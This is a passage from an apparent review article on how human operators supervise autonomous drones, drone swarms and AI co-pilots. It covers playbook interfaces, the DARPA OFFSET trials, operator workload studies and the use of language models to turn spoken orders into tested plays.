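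Some of the trouble came from overload and had little to do with trust. One operator who tried to manage all four drones left one circling a target for nearly five minutes before realising it had stopped following the plan. That operator missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. Another concentrated on two drones at a time and missed only three. A playbook might make the second strategy safer, because the operator could give the neglected drones a simple play. This is also the most plausible explanation of the 2010 result.

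Leaving the operator one important step may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people did a tracking task and a monitoring task by hand while a computer did none, some or all of a third task, targeting. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot released the weapon. Tracking was worst when people had no help, but they responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. A playbook could likewise have the operator start the risky steps of a play. This would probably stop working if the operator had to press a button for every step, since people soon press such buttons out of habit.

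Skill loss takes longer to become a problem. In a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues, airline pilots' recent flying experience influenced how well they hand-flew a landing approach with one engine out and a crosswind. Drone operators who use waypoints rather than a stick have less to forget, but they can still forget where the commands are and how wide a turn the drone needs. Switching from plays to individual commands will also slow them down at first. Regular practice without plays is the obvious remedy, but the squadron has to schedule time for it.

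### Twenty pilots and a software co-pilot

Airliners with one pilot would be a demanding test of recovery, because nobody else on board could take over. In 2021 Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa published an evaluation of a playbook for such a cockpit, in which software replaced the second pilot and the remaining pilot could call and modify plays to divide up the work. Twenty pilots tried it in a flight simulator. They preferred the playbook interface for working with the software, but said in interviews that it needed to communicate more like a person.

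Tokadlı and Dorneich, in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*, also report that the pilots were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and came to see themselves as supervisors. They relied on the playbook display to follow what the software was doing and why. At the end, some still preferred a human co-pilot.

These findings are about preference and teamwork, not how pilots coped with an abnormal event, so they don't show whether a playbook helps or hinders recovery. If anything, they make that question more urgent, because pilots who hand over nearly everything will get little practice at the tasks they must take back when the software fails.

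The same research also considered problems with the pilot. A pilot flying alone has no copilot to notice if they are ill, so Tokadlı and Dorneich want the software to check on the pilot and the division of tasks to be reconsidered if the pilot's performance drops. A similar problem arises when a drone operator stops answering messages. A play that needs approval at its next step will wait, so someone has to decide beforehand how long it should wait and what the drones should do after that.

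### When a surprise may be the right move

In the cases so far, something had gone wrong. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes a harder case. Major Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, was the service's first pilot to operate one of its new collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The software that flies them, which he calls an agent, works out its own actions instead of following a fixed script.

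On the first live flight with this software in one of the aircraft, it had to hold an altitude and speed while choosing which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. This would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. At one point the jet made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned in advance. He wanted to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which might have caused a collision.

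Search accepts that stepping in was right on a test flight, but argues that operators cannot keep treating every surprise as a fault, because these aircraft can behave in ways that are "both correct and unexpected". In his example, a patrol area loses one corner. A person would adjust the route slightly, while the agent might cut across to cover more ground. An operator who overrules every such move gets no more from the agent than from an ordinary drone.

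An example with invented numbers shows why the old rule worked and why it may stop working. Suppose an aircraft makes 1,000 turns, 20 of them faulty, and every faulty turn surprises the operator. With a familiar autopilot, perhaps one of the 980 good turns is also surprising, so 20 of the 21 surprises (95%) are faults. With an agent, 5% of the good turns, or 49, might be surprising, so only 20 of the 69 surprises (29%) are faults. A surprise is then much weaker evidence of a fault, even though the agent makes no more mistakes than the autopilot.

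Even though good surprises outnumber bad ones 49 to 20, overruling all of them is the better policy if a bad one does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. Near other aircraft, a bad surprise could cause a collision while a good one adds only a little coverage, so Search would have been right to step in even if the turn was sound. Over empty sea, it might be better to wait and see.

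Search gives no example from a real flight of a surprise that turned out to be correct. The one surprise he describes was a turn he judged to be wrong. His case for tolerating surprises therefore rests on what such software is built to do, and we don't yet know how often the good surprises will be worth having.

### What the operator needs to see

In the patrol example, an operator who sees an aircraft turn away well before the edge of its area can't tell from the turn alone why it happened. The software may have received notice that the corner is closed and found a good way round, or its navigation may be two kilometres out and wrongly place the aircraft at the edge already.

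A line on the map showing the next few minutes of the route would help the operator judge the turn. A route that goes round the closed corner and then rejoins the old patrol makes sense, but one that follows the whole boundary two kilometres too far in suggests a navigation error. The display should also show what prompted the turn, such as "corner closed at 14:10", so that the operator can check whether the corner was actually closed.

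A stated reason is not enough for the operator to judge what went wrong. If the software has the wrong position for the aircraft, it could report that it turned because it had reached the boundary, and that explanation would be clear but false. The operator also needs at least one piece of evidence that does not come from that software, such as a radar track drawn next to the aircraft's reported position.

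The operator also needs to know whether the software has been in this situation before. Search proposes using simulators to make a heatmap of how reliable an agent is at different tasks, and comparing the inputs it will receive during a mission with those it was trained on. He points out that an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in a differently shaped area. If so, closing a corner gives the aircraft a good reason to turn early but also takes the software out of the conditions in which it was trained, and a helpful display would report both.

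A new version of the software may contain a bug that makes an existing heatmap wrong, as Search acknowledges, and sensor data in combat may be worse than in the simulator. Even an accurate heatmap only gives an average over many turns, and the operator has to judge the current turn.

Another experiment that Tokadlı and Dorneich summarise suggests that where the explanation appears also matters. Forty-four people dealt with problems on a simulated Mars station with a software assistant. In one version, the assistant reported through a single panel of text and sound. The other version gave the same information and also showed the assistant's actions graphically across the whole display. People were quicker with the single panel when they had little to do, and quicker with the graphics when they were busy. They said the graphics gave them a better idea of what the assistant was doing and why.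 This is a reason to show a drone operator the explanation for a turn next to the aircraft on the map, since a surprise does less harm when the operator isn't busy.

People's opinions of autonomous pilots also seem to depend on how much authority the pilot has and whether it explains its decisions. *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots* (Agbeyibor, 2024) compared three kinds of AI pilot working with a surveillance crew on board. Participants were neutral about one that flew between waypoints, though they wanted to be able to modify its pattern. They disliked one that could reject their instructions, because it did not explain its decisions. They clearly preferred one that left the navigation to them and intervened only to keep the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons. This kind of pilot can still surprise its crew, but they know in advance why it would intervene.

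Designers can also limit how much damage a surprise can do. One method is a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that slows an aircraft's approach to a forbidden zone as it gets closer. If h is the distance to the zone, the rule might be

rate of change of h ≥ −0.05 × h,

with h in metres and time in seconds. At 1,000 metres, the aircraft may close the distance at up to 50 metres per second. At 200 metres the limit is 10, and at the edge it is zero, so the aircraft has to turn and fly alongside. Coogan and Feigh included this technique in a flight-simulator study with 27 participants, where it let an AI pilot avoid collisions early. The rule allows any manoeuvre that respects the limit, however odd it looks. It does depend on knowing h, so it would not protect an aircraft whose navigation was two kilometres out.

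All of this assumes that the operator has time to look. In an example from Search, a fighter pilot flying at full speed to intercept an enemy may be able to send the uncrewed aircraft only one instruction every five minutes. No display will help that pilot judge a twenty-second turn, so the pilot has to decide before take-off where to allow unexpected behaviour, perhaps anywhere over the sea but never within five kilometres of another friendly aircraft.

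## Orders to large swarms and orders in ordinary language

A pilot who can send only one order every five minutes can get more done if each order covers more vehicles, perhaps a hundred at once. Orders may also take less effort to give if the software accepts ordinary sentences, so that the pilot doesn't have to find the right play on a menu.

### Tactics for vehicles without names

An operator with four drones can remember that drone 2 is watching the road, but nobody can keep track of a hundred this way. For groups of that size, designers use swarm tactics, in which the operator gives a place and an aim, and software chooses the vehicles and replaces them when necessary.

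DARPA tested such tactics in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which aimed to have up to 250 small drones and ground robots help infantry in a city. Two teams ran exercises with their robots in mock towns on Army bases, the last at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Northrop Grumman led one team, and Raytheon BBN led the other, which included Oregon State University and SIFT, the firm behind Playbook. SIFT built the Raytheon team's interface, which showed the operator a model of the town in a virtual-reality headset. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023), which Miller co-wrote, calls the interface's tactics "a more narrow version of plays".

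The tactic for inspecting a building worked like this:

1. The operator clicked on the building, then on the tactic.
2. A program called the dispatcher looked for drones with the right cameras, enough battery and no other job, and picked the nearest. It needed four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres and planned its own route.
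4. At the building, the drones descended, sometimes to about 5 metres, to look for printed tags that stood in for people, bombs and clues.
5. Each drone flew back to its launch point when it had finished.

If the dispatcher could not find suitable drones, it reported this to the operator. The operator could also name particular vehicles or give the order to a group that already had a label.

An ordinary play such as "Overfly target" can also choose its own aircraft, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a swarm tactic can keep changing its members while it runs. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and some shifts lasted three and a half hours. Keeping one drone over a street for three hours takes at least nine 20-minute flights, and covering five streets takes 45. An operator who had to order every replacement would give 40 orders after launching the first five drones.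 In the Raytheon team's system, a drone with a low battery could request its own replacement. For jobs that needed constant cover, it stayed until the replacement arrived, as Julie Adams of Oregon State University explains in the university's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* People on the ground still had to change the batteries.

The library also had tactics for surrounding a place, patrolling a route, following someone and exploring inside buildings, along with simple commands such as "stop" and "return to launch". Designers could chain tactics together, as in "CoordinatedEngagement", which had drones surround a hazard, descend and then try to disable it. Before each shift, the team arranged tactics into a mission plan with several phases, and the operator started each phase by pressing a virtual button. A typical plan first had the robots inspect many buildings at once,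 then used their findings to locate a particular target.

Northrop Grumman's system had a similar structure. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues write in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) that playbooks inspired it. Its tactics broke down into simpler robot behaviours, called primitives, which used algorithms for jobs such as finding a route. The designers wanted people with no knowledge of robotics software to be able to write new tactics.

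### How far one operator got

At Fort Campbell, one Northrop Grumman user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The Raytheon team reports that one operator controlled up to 226. At least 43 of those must have been simulated, because the team had only 183 real vehicles.

Walker and colleagues also report that the team issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at Fort Campbell, compared with 33 at the previous exercise. They credit better menus and mission plans, which probably helped, but the swarm had also grown and the team had had more time to practise. The higher count could also mean that group orders were working less well, because an operator who inspects a building with one order needs fewer tactics than one who sends five drones there separately.

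Something like that did happen late in many missions. Early on, the operator could start large groups with a few clicks and watch. Later, the work often "devolved into more low-level, individual tasking", sometimes waypoint by waypoint. Walker and colleagues do not say what share of the orders went to single vehicles, but they explain why operators gave them:

- Some vehicles had faults that the dispatcher didn't know about. The operator had seen them misbehave and picked others by hand.
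- Some jobs needed one vehicle in an exact place, such as a robot to disable a hazard in a doorway.
- The team mixed real and simulated vehicles, and the dispatcher would choose either kind. Some jobs required real ones, and the safety crew needed to know how many real drones to expect in the air.

The last problem came from how the team ran the trials and wouldn't occur in a real mission. The other two would probably be worse in combat. Walker and colleagues conclude that designers should probably build controls for single vehicles first and add group orders as the automation improves. The team had started with group orders and had to add finer controls between exercises.

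Tactics also sometimes failed silently. One cause was that a vehicle already had a more important job, so the new order waited in a queue and the operator didn't know why nothing was moving. The designers then let the operator point at a vehicle to see its queue. This is useful for one vehicle, but checking a hundred that way would take up much of the time that group orders save.

### The operator's workload

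Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two operators over twelve shifts. Software estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were that high.

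Overload was more common when the operator had to keep many vehicles moving. On a day with visitors, the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area and tried to keep as many as possible active. Overload showed in 70 of 432 estimates (16%) during the visit and in 57 of 1,216 (5%) after most of the visitors had left. The operator reported very high stress during the visit, which may have raised the estimates.

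The longest overload in any shift lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day during a series of network failures, while the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. Equipment failures can evidently overload an operator even when the swarm is small.

Choosing vehicles by hand was also hard work. One operator described feeling "red lined" when they had to give detailed orders constantly and could not trust the automatic choice of vehicles. In one case, this operator had to select only the simulated drones in the launch area, knowing that a mistake could start a real one near the safety crew. By contrast, Adams says that workload hardly changed when an operator launched a mission plan. It rose while an operator prepared a play and fell once the play was under way.

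This supports using group orders, as long as the operator can trust the software to choose the vehicles. It supports the "Yes!" less strongly. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload with an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The estimates could not show when the operator had too much to look at, even though watching the swarm was a large part of the job. Both operators had also helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

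Other people also watched for danger, changed batteries and ran the dispatcher, and a team member told the operator which plans and tactics to issue. The trials show that one trained person can send orders to about a hundred vehicles over a shift, but not that one person can do all the work of commanding them.

### Why a short order can still make a lot of work

A group order takes about as long to give to fifty vehicles as to five, but more can go wrong with fifty. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines what happened when many drones took off from the same small launch area. The drones' satellite positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team parked them 5 metres apart. A drone whose path was blocked in the air had to hover while it looked for another route, which used up its short battery life. Drones returning for fresh batteries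 added to the congestion.

The operator normally gave the vehicles time to clear these blockages themselves, but on the day of the visit, the operator stepped in sooner to get the swarm moving, and workload rose. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm may do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while, because each new order makes the vehicles rearrange themselves. An interface could help by showing which blockages are already clearing.

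Suppose each vehicle needs a minute of help every two hours. Five vehicles then take up two and a half minutes of the operator's time per hour, and a hundred take up 50 minutes, however quickly the operator can give orders. To cut those 50 minutes to five, each vehicle would have to run for 20 hours between problems. The alternative is to abandon some of the vehicles that fail. The OFFSET teams could often do this because the drones were cheap and somebody could collect the crashed ones later, but a company flying parcels over a city could not.

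*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality headset that places a model of the mission area in front of an operator who has to look after every drone. In the study, six experienced drone pilots each supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes at a time. The drones inspected the buildings by themselves, but the pilot had to deal with problems such as lost satellite positions, and could change a drone's route or fly it by hand.

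| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (1 = best) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 = best) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (10 = highest) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the drop in pilots' awareness of the drones' condition came as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10. With 15, pilots tended to stop improving routes and to respond only to alarms. Xu and colleagues put the practical limit at 5 to 10 drones.

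The bottom row of the table is per drone, which makes the larger fleets look worse than they were. In total, the fleets covered about 198, 382 and 482 of the 532 points on the buildings. With 15 drones there was little left to inspect, which may explain why each one covered less. The number of simulated satellite failures also rose with fleet size, so the pilots had more problems to solve and more drones to watch.

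FleetScape had no group orders, and two pilots asked for a way to monitor and control drones in groups, for example by building. Grouping might help with routes and take-offs, but it would help less when a pilot still has to rescue each lost drone by hand. The FleetScape study doesn't contradict the OFFSET results, because its pilots were responsible for every drone. Neither study tested whether flexible orders help with large groups. RoboFlag raised that question because the advantage of flexible orders disappeared there at eight robots a side.

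### From a sentence to a play

The Raytheon team planned to rely heavily on speech. The operator would name the vehicles, then the action, then the place, using the radio alphabet for groups and areas. The team dropped this plan because the speech recogniser was old, the microphones were poor and the rooms were noisy. It kept the word order as a checklist for filling in a tactic, which operators found useful.

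Speech recognition is much better now, and a large language model can accept wording that nobody planned for. But robots also have to match the words to objects around them. Young and Kott give the example of a soldier who tells a team of robots to watch a shed in the back. The robots may not be able to tell which object on their map is the shed, or may not have mapped that area yet. A language model's general knowledge of sheds doesn't include the location of this one.

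The more cautious way to use a language model is to have it choose from the existing library. Suppose the operator with four drones says, "Keep an eye on the shed out back till five, and don't cross the river." A system of this kind could handle the sentence as follows:

1. The speech recogniser turns the sentence into text and shows it to the operator.
2. The language model receives the text, the list of plays with their blanks, and the places marked on the map. It has to answer in a fixed format, with the name of a play and a value for each blank.
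3. An ordinary program checks the answer. It rejects any play that isn't in the library and any value of the wrong kind, such as a road where the play needs a building.
4. If the map has two sheds, the program highlights both and asks which one the operator means.
5. The planner chooses a drone and a route, and checks the fuel and airspace.
6. The screen shows the completed order and draws the route, and the operator confirms or corrects it.

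After step 5, the order might look like this:

| Part of the order | Value | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play | Watch building | "Keep an eye on" |
| Place | Shed, 40 metres north of the main building | "The shed out back", confirmed on the map |
| End time | 17:00 | "Till five" |
| Vehicle | Drone 4 | Chosen by the planner |
| Not used | "Don't cross the river" | The play has no blank for forbidden areas |

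The last row is the most important. Miller's early playbook prototype could not accept prohibitions, so a translator attached to it could not pass this one on. The translator could easily produce a valid order that ignores the river. The system should show the operator any part of the sentence it could not use, and block the launch until the operator has dealt with it.

The screen should also build its summary from the completed order. If the language model rephrases the operator's sentence instead, the summary may mention the river even though the order doesn't.

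These checks catch impossible orders better than mistaken ones, as with a play picked wrongly from a menu. Suppose the model misreads 5% of orders and the operator catches four out of five mistakes at the confirmation step. In a shift of 147 orders, the model would make about seven mistakes and the operator would miss one or two. That many may be tolerable if the orders control cameras, but would be far too many if they control weapons.

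Orders in ordinary language will not always be faster than clicking, either. In the OFFSET interface, inspecting a building took as few as two clicks, and a spoken order that has to be confirmed is unlikely to be faster. Speech should help more when an order has several conditions, or when the operator doesn't know the name of the play. A sensible interface would let the operator click on the shed and say "watch this till five" instead of having to describe the place.

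### Letting the model write the plan

A language model can also write a new plan, or a program that controls the drones directly, which is most attractive when no play fits. If the truck turns onto a farm track, the operator could say, "Follow it, but stay far enough back that the driver won't hear you." The model might write a short program that checks the truck's position every few seconds and keeps a drone 400 metres behind it.

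Such a program could be exactly what the operator needs, and could be ready in less time than it takes to steer the drone by hand, but nobody has tested it. If the camera loses the truck under some trees, the program might keep using the last known position, or treat the missing position as zero and send the drone far off course. The designer of a "follow vehicle" play would have had time to find that mistake, but an operator can't stop to read code while the truck is driving away.

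Software can do some of the checking. It can run the program in a simulator first, limit which commands the program may use, and stop the drone at a boundary whatever the program does. It can also check a plan against rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must happen and when. For example,

G(not over river) and F(shed photographed)

means that the drone must never be over the river and must photograph the shed at some point. Here G stands for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment". A program can test a plan against this rule without any judgement about language. Someone or something still has to write the rule correctly, however. If the operator meant the whole far bank as well as the water, a plan could pass the test and still be wrong.

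*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with temporal logic to control a swarm. In its user study, experts and non-experts worked both fully by hand and with the system, while the researchers recorded heart rate and skin response and collected NASA-TLX ratings. Participants were under less pressure when the system completed a series of subtasks without help than when the series failed and they had to go back to the language model.

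As with plays, much of the effort may come from repairs. Comparing the system with fully manual control also does not show how much of any benefit comes from language, because the system automates much of the work too. To separate the two effects, researchers could give two groups of operators the same planner and tactics, and have one group give orders in sentences and the other use menus. They would need to record the time per order including repairs, the share of orders that matched what the operator meant, and the number of unsafe or impossible plans that reached the vehicles.

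### Which approach is closer to delegation

The two uses of a language model differ most clearly when set against Miller's six requirements for delegation.

| Requirement | Choosing a stored play | Writing a new plan or code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator keeps responsibility and authority | Met, if the operator can check and cancel the order | Doubtful, if the operator has no time to understand the plan |
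| Orders can be as detailed as the operator likes | Partly met, because each detail needs a blank | Met, within what the vehicles can do |
| The software knows the work | Met for jobs in the library | Varies from one request to the next |
| The operator knows the software's limits | Partly met, because the operator can learn the library | Mostly unmet, because the limits are hard to predict |
| Both sides share a language for orders | Met, if the operator knows what each play means | Easy to speak, but without fixed meanings |
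| Each order marks out what the software may decide | Met by the definition of the play | Met only if someone adds explicit limits |

Choosing a stored play is the better option, mainly because people have tested the plays and can learn them. Unlike a menu, a text box doesn't show what the library contains, so an operator who can type anything may assume the software can do anything. Listing the nearest plays as the operator types would help.

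The best compromise for unfamiliar jobs is probably to let the model combine tested tactics into a new sequence, as designers did to build "CoordinatedEngagement". The operator would then see familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, which is easier to check than code. If a new sequence works well, the designers could test it and later add it to the library.

Ordinary language could also record the purpose of an order. In one OFFSET shift, two operators commanded the Raytheon team's swarm, each in charge of half of the team's area. Walker and colleagues noticed that each operator could see the other's tactics but could only guess their purpose. If the system kept the original sentence, such as "find out whether the medics can use the north street", a colleague could take over the job without a long conversation. Recording the purpose would be useful even if the software never acted on it.

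The Pentagon is pursuing plain-language commands through the Defense Innovation Unit's orchestration challenge, whose results are not yet out. A successful demonstration would show that the software can turn a commander's words into workable orders. The challenge would also have to test the same fleet with well-designed menus to show that plain language lowers workload.
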